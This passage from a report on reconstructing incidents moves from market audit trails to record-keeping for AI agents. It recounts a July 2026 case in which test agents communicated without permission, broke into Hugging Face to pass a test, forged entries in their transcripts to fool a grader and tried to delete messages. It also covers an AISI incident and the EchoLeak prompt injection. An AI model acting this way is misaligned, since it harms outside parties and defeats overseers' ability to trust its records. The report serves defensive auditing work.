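The method also misses information that travels outside the system. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who enters a request on a second computer. The friend's request depended on the first one, but the system has no record of the call and may give the friend's request a lower number. Lamport showed that physical clocks can prevent this error if they differ by less than the shortest time a message needs to travel between the two places. Light takes nearly 4 milliseconds to cover the distance between Chicago and New York. Clocks that agree to within a millisecond would therefore always put a Chicago trade before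 any New York trade that responded to it, while clocks that may differ by 100 milliseconds could reverse the order.

### Trace identifiers

Engineers who run large online services commonly use a simpler method. When a customer's request arrives, software gives it a random trace identifier. Each service that handles part of the work gives that part its own identifier and passes both identifiers along with every call it makes. It also records both, together with the identifier of the part that called it. Afterwards, engineers can gather all the records from one trace and link each part to the one that called it, which produces a tree of calls. The tree does not depend on any clock, although timestamps still help to show where a request got stuck. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, has published a common format, *Trace Context*, so services built by different companies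 can pass on each other's identifiers.

If one service fails to pass the identifier on, everything it triggers looks like new, unconnected work. Traces are also poor at showing how two separate pieces of work interfere with each other. In the AWS outage of October 2025, two Enactors changed the same list of internet addresses, and a trace of either one would have shown only its own steps. An investigator would also need a history of the list that records each change, the plan it applied and the plan it replaced.

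### Fourteen years to build an audit trail

The SEC proposed a Consolidated Audit Trail for US share markets on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the flash crash. At the time, regulators had to combine several partial sources, which was slow and error-prone, partly because records of the same order often had no identifier in common. One of these sources was the "electronic blue sheet". The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains that blue sheets list only completed trades. They leave out cancelled orders, so they are little use for detecting spoofing.

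The trail supplies those identifiers. Brokers and exchanges report each step in an order's life, including arrival, any routing to another firm, changes, cancellation and execution. A central database matches the identifiers at every handover, joins the steps into what the plan calls a "daisy chain", and gives the chain a single number. With such a chain, an investigator should be able to start from any of Knight Capital's unwanted trades and work back to the customer's order.

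Firms must report by 8 am on the day after a trade. Regulators can see unlinked data a day later, and the corrected and linked version arrives six days after the trade. A code for each customer also lets regulators follow one person's trading across several brokers.

The audit trail took far longer to build than the SEC had hoped. On 11 July 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to design and run the trail jointly. It didn't approve their plan until 15 November 2016. In 2019 the SEC proposed making them publish quarterly progress reports and accept financial accountability (*Proposed Amendments to the National Market System Plan*, 2019). In 2020 it allowed brokers to begin reporting in five phases. The exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the trail was complete on 15 July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash.

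By then the trail was also much bigger than planned. The 2016 plan was for about 58 billion records a day, but in 2024 the trail took in 154 trillion events, or roughly 611 billion per trading day. One reason is the growth in options activity. The median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025. The SEC had expected running costs of $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

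Some of the savings come from keeping records for less time. The operators may now delete records after three years, and options market makers' quotes after six months. If a case about share trading came to light as late as Navinder Sarao's did, almost five years after the flash crash, the linked records might be gone.

The trail also would not have contained Sarao's orders or the large sell program that the official report blamed, because both were in the E-mini, a futures contract, and the trail covers only shares and listed options. It would mainly have helped with the other half of the investigation, the thousands of shares that traded on many exchanges. Investigators would still have needed accurate clocks to match the two halves.

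### Clock rules in the United States and Europe

The trail's rules require exchanges to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds (a tenth of a millisecond) of official US time but allow brokers' clocks to be off by 50 milliseconds, according to the CAT NMS Plan's *What are the CAT clock synchronization standards for CAT Reporters?*. The tolerance for events that people enter by hand is one second.

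The 50-millisecond tolerance was tighter than the one second FINRA had previously allowed brokers, which it no longer considered appropriate for computer systems, according to a notice from the SEC (2016). But when the SEC put the audit trail's plan out for comment that spring, Kara Stein, one of its commissioners, objected that with clocks up to 50 milliseconds out, regulators could determine the order of only 8% of unrelated share trades, Markets Media reported. David Weiss, an analyst at the research firm Aite Group, pointed out to Markets Media that high-frequency trades can happen in less than 100 microseconds. He suggested tying each firm's tolerance to the speed of its fastest orders.

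The approved plan required exchanges to meet the finer standard but left brokers at 50 milliseconds. Many people involved still thought regulators had not gone far enough, according to WatersTechnology's *Clock Synchronization for CAT Plan Still Lacking, Sources Say*. The exchanges and FINRA surveyed brokers the next year and decided that no change was necessary or appropriate, according to the CAT NMS Plan's *Clock Synchronization Assessment* (2017).

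Stein's figure concerns "unrelated" trades because the identifiers within one order's chain give the sequence even when the clocks are poor. But a trade in one chain can provoke a trade in another. Suppose a firm sells shares, and another firm's program sees the lower price and sells too. The program got that price from a price feed, and the trail does not record which prices it had read. The SEC originally required the trail to link public price data with orders, but has since waived this requirement. Even with that link, regulators would know only which prices were available. They would still have to compare timestamps from different clocks to work out who reacted to whom, which mattered so much in 2010 and 2016.

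European rules on clock accuracy are stricter. MiFID II, the European Union's main law on financial markets, has applied since January 2018. Its original clock standard, Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/574, allowed less clock error for faster trading, much as Weiss suggested.

| Type of trading | US audit trail | MiFID II, original standard |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges and other venues | 100 microseconds for exchanges | 100 microseconds, or 1 millisecond for slower venues |
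| Firms using high-frequency methods | 50 milliseconds | 100 microseconds |
| Other electronic trading by firms | 50 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Trading by voice or by hand | 1 second | 1 second |

Under the European clock tolerance, investigators can tell which of two high-frequency firms acted first if their timestamps are more than 200 microseconds apart, while the American tolerance requires a gap of more than 100 milliseconds. But Europe has no central database that links orders across all its venues. Each venue keeps its own order records, and regulators have to ask for them. An investigator in Europe might therefore have better timestamps but spend longer collecting and joining the records.

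### Objections to the trail, and its future

The main objection to the trail has been privacy. Chris Iacovella, who heads the American Securities Association, a trade group, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed people to warrantless surveillance and foreign hackers (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Other critics have used the word "Orwellian" (PLANADVISER, *Consolidated Audit Trail Revamp Backed by SIFMA, Investment Trade Groups*).

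The SEC has largely given way on this point. In 2020 it let the operators stop collecting social security numbers, and in 2025 it let them stop collecting the names, addresses and birth years of US investors. It made these changes permanent in January 2026 and allowed the operators to remove older personal data. Brokers now convert a social security number into another value and report that value instead, and the trail turns it into the customer code. Regulators can still see that the same customer traded through five brokers, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is.

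Each field removed from the trail means investigators must make more of the manual requests that the trail was supposed to replace. The operators have also asked for views on abolishing the customer codes. Brokers' representatives worried that this would bring them more enquiries, and the New York Stock Exchange said that its exchanges needed the codes to do their regulatory work.

Opponents have also gone to court. One lawsuit in Texas disputes the SEC's power to order the trail at all. The SEC says the Securities Exchange Act gives it that power, and the judge put the case on hold until July 2026. In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the arrangement for sharing the trail's costs between exchanges and brokers. The SEC approved a revised version on 16 March 2026, and opponents went back to court eight days later.

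Many of the trail's critics want to change who runs it rather than abolish it. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents brokers and banks, has urged the SEC to take control of the trail and fund it through its own budget. FINRA (2026) defended the trail as essential to overseeing the markets.

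On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the audit trail itself with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same data. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Most clocks would have a tolerance of 50 milliseconds, and firms would have to keep logs of their clock checks for at least three years. After an incident, an investigator could use these logs to find a broker's actual clock error, say 2 milliseconds, instead of assuming the full 50.

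There is no public evidence that the trail has shortened an investigation. The SEC says that regulators use the trail's order data to investigate manipulation such as spoofing, but in April 2026 it was still asking the public whether regulators needed the trail for their work. Investigations are usually confidential, so the trail may have saved time that outsiders cannot see.

The shared audit trail could plausibly save investigators some time. Assembling data took up much of the 2010 investigation, and the trail now provides linked records on the sixth day. But interviews, analysis and drafting would take as long as before. The investigation of the 2014 Treasury move took about nine months even with detailed records.

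### What messages between agents should carry

AI agents usually act more slowly than trading programs, because a language model often needs seconds to produce its next step. Ordinary computers that set their clocks over the internet tend to agree to within tens of milliseconds, which is often close enough to order two agents' actions. Large groups of agents working in parallel, and the fast software they call, will still produce some events too close together to order this way, so better clocks would help, but only occasionally.

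It is usually harder to tell what an agent had read before it acted. Suppose two agents post notes to a shared file at 10:00 and 10:01, and a third agent deletes a database at 10:05. The timestamps show that both notes existed before the deletion. But if the third agent last opened the file at 9:59, it had seen neither note.

Identifiers would let investigators answer this directly. Each message needs its own identifier and a record of its sender, its receiver, and the identifiers of its predecessors, which are the messages the sender had read since it last sent one. The same applies to actions such as the deletion. An investigator could follow these links backwards to recover the causal order without comparing timestamps, much as with a vector clock. Any agent that opens a shared file is a receiver, so the file's software has to record each read as well as each change. The US audit trail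 records what firms sent but not which prices they had read.

The scaffold should attach the identifiers, because a model may leave them out or get them wrong. They matter most when an agent summarises. If an agent reads ten messages and sends another agent one paragraph about them, the wording may not show which message a bad instruction came from. If the paragraph carries the identifiers of those ten messages, the investigator can limit the search to them.

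Companies whose agents deal with each other would also have to agree on a format in advance. The US trail accepts data in several formats, and its operator uses computing power to convert them. Identifiers like the customer codes would reduce the privacy problem, because they can link a party's actions without naming the party.

Causal order becomes less informative when agents read a lot. If an agent reads 200 messages before acting, its action has at least 200 predecessors, and the links give no reason to suspect one more than another. To find the message that led to the action, investigators would have to remove or change messages and see whether the agent still did the same thing.

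## A reconstruction of interacting AI agents: the July 2026 Hugging Face incident

Investigators had to untangle messages between agents on a large scale in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability found a way to communicate with each other, which OpenAI had not permitted. Many of them then broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to pass the test, though nobody had told them to attack another company. Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a team from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research have each published an account, working from different records.

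### How two companies connected their records

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after the intrusion ended |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face discloses the intrusion (first account) | 16 July | 3 |
| The two companies connect their records | 20 July | 7 |
| OpenAI discloses that its models were involved | 21 July | 8 |
| Hugging Face publishes a detailed timeline | 27 July | 14 |
| OpenAI presents findings at a security conference | 5 August | 23 |
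| OpenAI and the METR and Redwood team publish reports (full accounts) | 26 August | 44 |

The intrusion ran from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes it to an "autonomous AI agent system" working through many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The company did not know which model had powered the attack. It had records of what the attacker had done on its systems, but none from whoever was running the agents.

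OpenAI had those records but did not know they mattered. According to a technical report from OpenAI, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI set off an investigation, and responders found Hugging Face login credentials among preserved files. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two because of the break-in. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the story.

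Hugging Face had also come across the name of one of OpenAI's servers and the same outside storage account that OpenAI had just identified. These shared details served much the same purpose as the order identifiers in the US audit trail, although nobody had planned it.

Luck also helped OpenAI discover its role. The alert came from later activity against OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says that activity did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the discovery might have taken much longer.

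OpenAI's staff had also missed earlier chances. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. On 27 June responders to another alert traced the activity to the same kind of test, and on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. The leaders who handled a related server failure on 5 July did not realise how significant the message board was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed signs. Like the cloud companies, OpenAI held all this evidence itself, but weeks passed before anyone put it together.

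### From one agent to seven hundred

Hugging Face published its timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced its summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The timeline covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from early on 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. That is an average of one action every 22 seconds for about four and a half days.

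Hugging Face could not have assembled this reconstruction from its own logs alone. The agents had worked from a sandbox hosted by another company. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from that sandbox, then matched them with its own. A companion web page, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, animates 17,613 of the recorded actions without running any model again.

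The timeline still referred to "the agent", in the singular. Two days later Adrien Carreira, who helped write it, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The estimated number of agents changed greatly on 26 August, when *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. Hugging Face had not necessarily misread its logs, since many of the commands reached it through a shared sandbox and did not show which of several hundred agents had written them. Each of OpenAI's transcripts covered a single agent, so investigators could count the agents.

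The explanation of the motive also changed. Hugging Face inferred that the agent wanted to steal the test's answers. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that most of the agents already had the correct answer, but often carried on for days because they thought the grader would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's grader did not check this.

OpenAI learned this from the agents' reasoning traces, which are not always reliable. In this case, the agents' behaviour supports what they wrote, because they continued after finding the answer. They would have had no reason to do so if the answer had been their only goal.

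Even the start date depends on what one counts. Hugging Face starts its timeline on 9 July, with the first actions it recovered from the outside sandbox, while OpenAI dates the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July.

The account kept changing after the August reports. On 16 September, CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026) cited researchers who had found that OpenAI's agents hijacked user accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities as early as May. OpenAI had already disclosed that agents used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but said it had no evidence linking this to the July intrusion.

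### The evidence and its gaps

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including reasoning traces. The copy had 1.2 million entries, which came to just over 70,000 messages and files because the agents had split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces. The team also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. It could not search OpenAI's systems itself and had to ask for any further data.

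The team needed three visits to get a nearly complete set of transcripts. For the first two, OpenAI supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. To test how much these covered, the team drew a random sample of messages from the board and found 15 about the attack, but could trace only three of them to an agent in the set. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the set held roughly 30% of the activity. A search for known steps tends to miss agents that did something investigators do not yet know about.

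For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had interacted with the message board, which produced nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. This time the team sampled 100 messages and traced 93 of them to the exact actions that wrote them. Another six appeared to come from agents in the set, and one remained untraced. The team concluded that it had captured just over 90% of the activity on the board. Some of the missing activity was lost when an agent's sandbox reset to an earlier state, and some transcripts ended too soon. The agents also communicated in other places, though probably much less.

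The later visits delayed publication but improved the findings. The team sent OpenAI its first draft on 1 August, 19 days after the intrusion, and was later willing to publish with the gaps in its data clearly described. The team learned only on the third visit that agents had succeeded in putting false entries into their own transcripts.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain such entries, in which the recorded result of a command is not what happened. The agents tried to alter their records because they expected the grader to read them. All the cases the team found were small and looked like experiments, but a more skilful forgery would be harder to spot. The market investigators did not face this problem, because Navinder Sarao misled other traders but could not change the exchange's record of his orders.

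Agents also tried to delete messages from the board. The team saw no attempt succeed, but could not rule out that one had. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board, agents had gained enough control of the system to make deletion feasible. Tamper-evident logs, which reveal later changes, would help investigators detect deletions, but not entries that were false when written.

Another serious gap in the transcripts was that they gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not recover these with the time and computing power available. The team therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by checking a clock, and spaced the actions between those moments evenly. If an agent saw the time at 10:00 and again at 10:10, with nine actions in between, this method puts the fifth action at 10:05.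 But if the first action took eight minutes, the fifth happened after 10:08.

To measure the error, the team took about 139,000 known times, hid each in turn and estimated it from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. This test understates the error, because it mostly covers stretches in which agents saw the time often. The team also checked its times for 20 actions against exact times from OpenAI. Its times were right to within seconds for the ten actions where an agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten where the team had estimated it.

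That is accurate enough for an hour-by-hour history of the attack, but it often cannot show which of two agents acted first. The team therefore relied heavily on causal order, tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them.

The investigators also could not test the main model. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. OpenAI stopped running the internal model on 25 July, four days before the outside team arrived, then encrypted it and closed it to its own researchers. This was a reasonable way to contain a dangerous system, but it meant that nobody on the team could put an agent back in the same situation to see what it would do. Investigators need the model to be preserved for such reruns.

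### Questions outside the investigation

Some of the gaps came from the terms of the investigation. OpenAI and the team agreed on seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and how they reasoned, and OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well the safeguards worked, how well OpenAI investigated, and the agents' later activity against OpenAI's own systems.

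OpenAI could remove non-public information from the team's report. Wijk and colleagues say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also say that some of their judgement calls during drafting and redaction were influenced by the possibility that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators. They stand by their conclusions, but this influence may explain why a passage seems mild.

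The public therefore depends mainly on OpenAI to explain the cause. The company named four patterns that contributed: cheating to earn a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. It did not say how much each one mattered, so its explanation of the cause belongs in the middle grade of conclusiveness.

The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that, according to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents probably turned to the board because they were stuck. Being stuck may also have kept them running longer, giving them more time to find the board.

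The two reports published on 26 August do not fully confirm each other. OpenAI used the outside team's work in its report, but the team did not see that report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims. Neither report is a legal finding. Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the main US computer crime law, and compared the incident with the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988.

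### AI systems as investigators

Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse its log of more than 17,000 events, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but the work involved submitting real attack commands, and the models' safety filters blocked it because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. This also kept the attack data and stolen credentials on its own machines. Wijk and colleagues had similar trouble until OpenAI gave them access to a model without safety filters.

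The log was long and confusing. SANS, an organisation that trains security professionals, describes it as polluted with agents' monologues and with test code that looked like real attack tools. SANS advises victims to rebuild their systems from clean copies instead of reconstructing an attack that agents may have partly imagined. Rebuilding is a good way to restore a service safely, but it would not have revealed whose agents had broken in.

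The outside team had far more to read. Many of its 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Even if each were only one million tokens long, one person reading full time would need more than thirty years to finish them. The team had six days at OpenAI and used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Running them cost about $400,000, which OpenAI covered with free credits.

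These analysis agents traced messages to their authors, built the method for estimating times and ran twelve searches through all the transcripts. Each search looked for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or trying to deceive people. The figure of 700 attackers comes from one of these searches, so it is largely an AI system's count, and people checked only part of the work behind it.

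People still had to read the results. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the team did not have time to read much of the analysis from three of the twelve searches.

The team caught several errors, some of them late. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed all the false entries. Wijk and colleagues believe a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes.

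Bias was harder to correct than simple errors. The analysis agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent proposed a harmful change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not say clearly that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent, which the team had asked to review the case, suggested that the first had made too much of it, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

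GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, because it was one of the two models under investigation. The team did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have reduced this risk, as GLM-5.2 did for Hugging Face, though it could still have made the same kinds of error.

These problems affect some findings more than others. The number of messages on the board is fairly reliable, because anyone with the data can count them again. The estimate of how much activity the transcripts cover is fairly reliable too, since OpenAI repeated an earlier version of that test with a larger sample. Claims about what agents intended, or how skilfully they worked together, depend much more on summaries by the analysis agents. The team says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than of simpler ones that people can examine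 by hand. It also says that, without AI, a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a much smaller incident the same month. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. They stopped all the tests within about an hour, and AISI published its account about a week later.

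AISI had given agents with internet access a hacking challenge 122 times, using seven models. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI held the transcripts of every run, so it did not have to ask another company for them. With only 122 runs, it could have experts read transcripts as well as scan them automatically. It could also compare runs to test whether a faulty prompt explained the rule-breaking. In some runs, the prompt had led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution. But agents also broke the rules when they had the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

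The runs are less useful for comparing models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 carried out 17 of the 19 actions, in 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. However, most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused messages and accounts that it had left in public. Because the runs influenced each other, counting them as separate trials would exaggerate the evidence against Mythos 5.

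Even with all the transcripts, AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or to what extent it thought the situation was fictional. AISI describes the evidence so far as mixed.

AISI's account took a week and the Hugging Face incident's took 44 days, but these two cases cannot show how much difference a single record-holder makes. AISI's was a first account by the operator, which Hugging Face produced in three days and OpenAI in eight. The 44 days were for a full account with outside investigators, and AISI was still agreeing the scope of an outside review by METR when it published. The incidents also differed in size and in the number of companies involved.

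They also cannot show how common such incidents are. Both happened during hacking tests with some safeguards switched off, and in each case the operator discovered the incident through general security alerts and chose to publish. An incident that set off no alert would not be in the sample.

The Hugging Face case counts against the idea that incidents among AI agents must take longer to explain than market crashes. Hundreds of agents took part, the records were split between companies, the actions had no timestamps, and nobody on the outside team could rerun the main model. A detailed account still appeared after 44 days, compared with 98 for the sterling crash and 147 for the flash crash. It helped that the agents had written down much of their reasoning and that other AI systems could read it. But the outside team was mainly establishing what happened in what order, and how. Its terms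 excluded many of the questions about cause and responsibility, which took the longest to answer in the market cases.

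## What to record about AI agents that interact

The transcripts from the July 2026 incident did not include the time of each action, although the software running the agents could easily have recorded it. An operator can avoid many such gaps by listing the questions an investigator would ask, then working out which records are needed to answer them.

### Factors and evidence

As a starting point, Ezell and colleagues identify three kinds of factor that can contribute to an incident. System factors come from how the developer built the agent and stay the same from one use to the next. Contextual factors come from the particular task. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent handles the task, such as overlooking something or choosing badly. "Cognitive" here describes observable behaviour and does not imply that agents think like humans.

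| Factor | Example | Records that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| System | In May 2025, a change to the standing instructions of xAI's Grok chatbot led it to raise a political topic in unrelated conversations | System prompts, change logs, scaffold logs |
| Contextual | A limit on database requests stops a support agent from seeing a customer's orders, so it gives generic advice | The user's request, tool errors, information the agent received |
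| Cognitive | A programming agent overlooks existing code and plans to write a duplicate | Reasoning trace, responses, actions |

To test for these factors, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and of each part of the scaffold, such as a web page the agent read. System documentation and access include change logs, software versions and, in serious cases, the chance to run the same model again. Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do and the tool's state, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used the cart.

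The EchoLeak flaw shows why public information is rarely enough to explain an incident. In 2025, security researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, reveal private data. The scaffold's failure to filter out the email or block the reply was a system factor, and the email itself was a contextual factor. But Copilot may have mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's, or it may have recognized them as malicious and followed them anyway, and these errors might need different fixes. Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need detailed activity logs and reasoning traces to work out why Copilot complied.

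They recommend that developers keep complete inputs and outputs for every component by default, even if incident reports contain only a redacted part.

### What interaction adds

Suppose the two manufacturers from the chip auction replace their bidding programs with AI agents. The agents agree to order 1,000 chips between them to qualify for a discount, with 600 for Firm A and 400 for Firm B. Firm B then receives 4,000, because ten minutes before the order another of its agents had changed a shared order form to count packs of ten. The buying agent's transcript shows an order for 400, so anyone who read only that transcript would find no mistake.

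Shared files and services therefore need their own histories, showing each change, the agent that made it and the version it replaced. *Beyond Predictable Paths* extends Ezell and colleagues' list for security incidents, adding what agents read from and wrote to memory, their messages to each other, and the chain of delegation from whoever started the task. It also separates what the design allowed an agent to do from what the agent did, since an agent may have access to twenty tools and use two.

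An agent may never open a message it receives, so *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a record format that logs the passages that entered the model's input rather than everything the agent could have looked up.

Text that an agent has read may not stay in its input. When a long run fills the available space, the scaffold replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which compaction preserved only 17% of users' constraints on average. If a manager at Firm B had set a limit of 500 chips and a summary left it out, the agent would have read the limit but no longer had it in its input when placing the order. The log should keep each summary and the text it replaced.

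Notes that agents save for later runs can change in a similar way. When software merges stored notes, it can keep a claim but drop the limits on its use, so a supplier's suggestion might become a standing rule. Shah and Kathrotia call this authority collapse. Researchers saw it in 48 of the 49 combinations of memory system and model they tested.

Records of approvals need just as much detail. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives an invented case in which an agent emails a document to a press address after a user confirms in a chat window. The mail server's log confirms the delivery, but the system that issues permissions has no approval on record for that recipient and document. The chat log shows only that somebody's account confirmed something. A usable record has to identify what the person approved. It also has to count how many times the approval is used, because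 an agent that retries or restarts after a crash can use it more than once.

Investigators also need a record of failed attempts. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent modifies it, and a person approves the new version. If the log held only the final email, an auditor could not tell whether the agent had worked around the policy.

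### A record of one message

The table shows a record that Firm A's scaffold might write when its agent proposes the joint order. All the values are invented.

| Field | Sample value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Message identifier | A-4471 | Which message is this, in both firms' logs? |
| Task identifier | joint-order-88 | Which piece of work did it belong to? |
| Sender and recipient | Firm A, buying agent 2, run 316; Firm B, buying agent 1 | Who sent it, and to whom? |
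| Time | 14:02:07.310, clock within 50 ms | When did the agent send it, and how exact is the time? |
| Text | "We will buy 600 chips at $98 each if you buy 400." | What did the agent propose? |
| Read since its last message | Message B-2093; price file, version 17; memory note 52 | What new information could have influenced it? |
| Full input | Stored copy 90112 | What was in the model's input, including summaries of older text? |
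| Acting for | Firm A's planning agent, for its purchasing manager | Who delegated the task? |
| Approval | G-118: up to $60,000, joint order with Firm B, expires 17:00; first use | Did anyone permit this, and on what terms? |
| Versions | Model 3.1, scaffold 8.4, system prompt 12 | Which software should investigators examine or rerun? |
| Previous record's fingerprint | 9f2c… | Has anyone changed the log? |

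At $98 each, 600 chips cost $58,800, so the proposal was within the approved limit.

Firm B's scaffold should write a matching record with the same message identifier, a fingerprint of the text it received, the time of arrival, and the step at which the text entered the model's input. Investigators could then check whether the message changed on the way and whether Firm B's agent had it when placing the order. The order needs a similar record that includes the version number of the order form, from which investigators would find the change from single chips to packs of ten.

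Some software already links events like this. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system in which every event has an identifier, an actor and, if another event triggered it, a "caused_by" pointer to that event. Despite its name, the pointer shows only which event prompted the software to act. The agent's decision may have depended on something else in its input, which is why the sample record lists everything the agent had newly read.

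Leaving a single field out of a log can make a question unanswerable. If a firm's policy requires approval before every order but its records have no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether its agents complied. Nian and colleagues point out that this is true however many events the log contains.

### What a hash chain detects

Someone may have a reason to change these records after an incident, and a hash chain can help reveal such changes. Each entry gets a hash, a short fingerprint computed from its data and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry changes the hashes of all later ones. The method is decades old, and *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for preserving evidence of agent runs, traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamps.

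A toy version computes each order's fingerprint by adding the previous fingerprint to the new quantity, multiplying by 17 and keeping the last three digits. The chain starts from zero, so a first order for 612 chips gives 612 × 17 = 10,404 and a fingerprint of 404. The next order, for 405 chips, gives (404 + 405) × 17 = 13,753 and a fingerprint of 753. If somebody later changes 405 to 450, recomputing the fingerprint gives 518, which doesn't match the recorded 753.

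| Entry | Quantity ordered | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 612 | 404 | 404 |
| 2 | 405, changed to 450 | 753 | 518 |
| 3 | 238 | 847 | 852 |

An auditor who recomputes the chain will see that it stops matching at entry 2. This toy rule is easy to cheat, since changing 405 to 1,405 gives the same last three digits. Real hash functions make it practically impossible to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

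Deleting entry 3 would leave no such mismatch, because the first two entries form a valid chain on their own. Someone who controls the whole log could also change entry 2 and recompute every fingerprint after it. *BioFirewall* (2026), a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, acknowledges both weaknesses in its own log. The remedy is to regularly give an outside party the latest fingerprint and the number of entries. An outsider who holds "847, three entries" can detect either change. Shah and Kathrotia report that *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which can publish its fingerprints on a public ledger, detected edits, deletions and reordering in tests on synthetic data.

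But a hash chain cannot correct an entry that was false when the software wrote it. If an agent orders 405 chips and the software records 40, the chain will protect the wrong number. If the software never records the order, there is no entry to check. The false command results that agents put into their own transcripts in July 2026 would have passed this kind of audit. Zhao and colleagues borrow from financial auditing the distinction between whether the recorded events happened and whether every event was recorded, and a hash chain establishes neither.

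### A recorder outside the agent's reach

To find false or missing entries, investigators need a second account of the same events, written by something the agent cannot control. Shah and Kathrotia have the scaffold write the records, because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted. They assume that an attacker working through the agent cannot alter the scaffold or the store that holds the records. That assumption looks optimistic after July 2026, when agents gained enough control of the system holding their messages that they could feasibly have deleted those messages.

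*Hearsay* (2026), a study of the logs that scaffolds write, treats the scaffold as a possible adversary. A scaffold has to call the model, so a separate process on the model's side can log every request and reply where the scaffold cannot reach them. Investigators then compare the two logs. Items found only in the outside log were omitted from the scaffold's log, and items found only in the scaffold's log were fabricated or rewritten.

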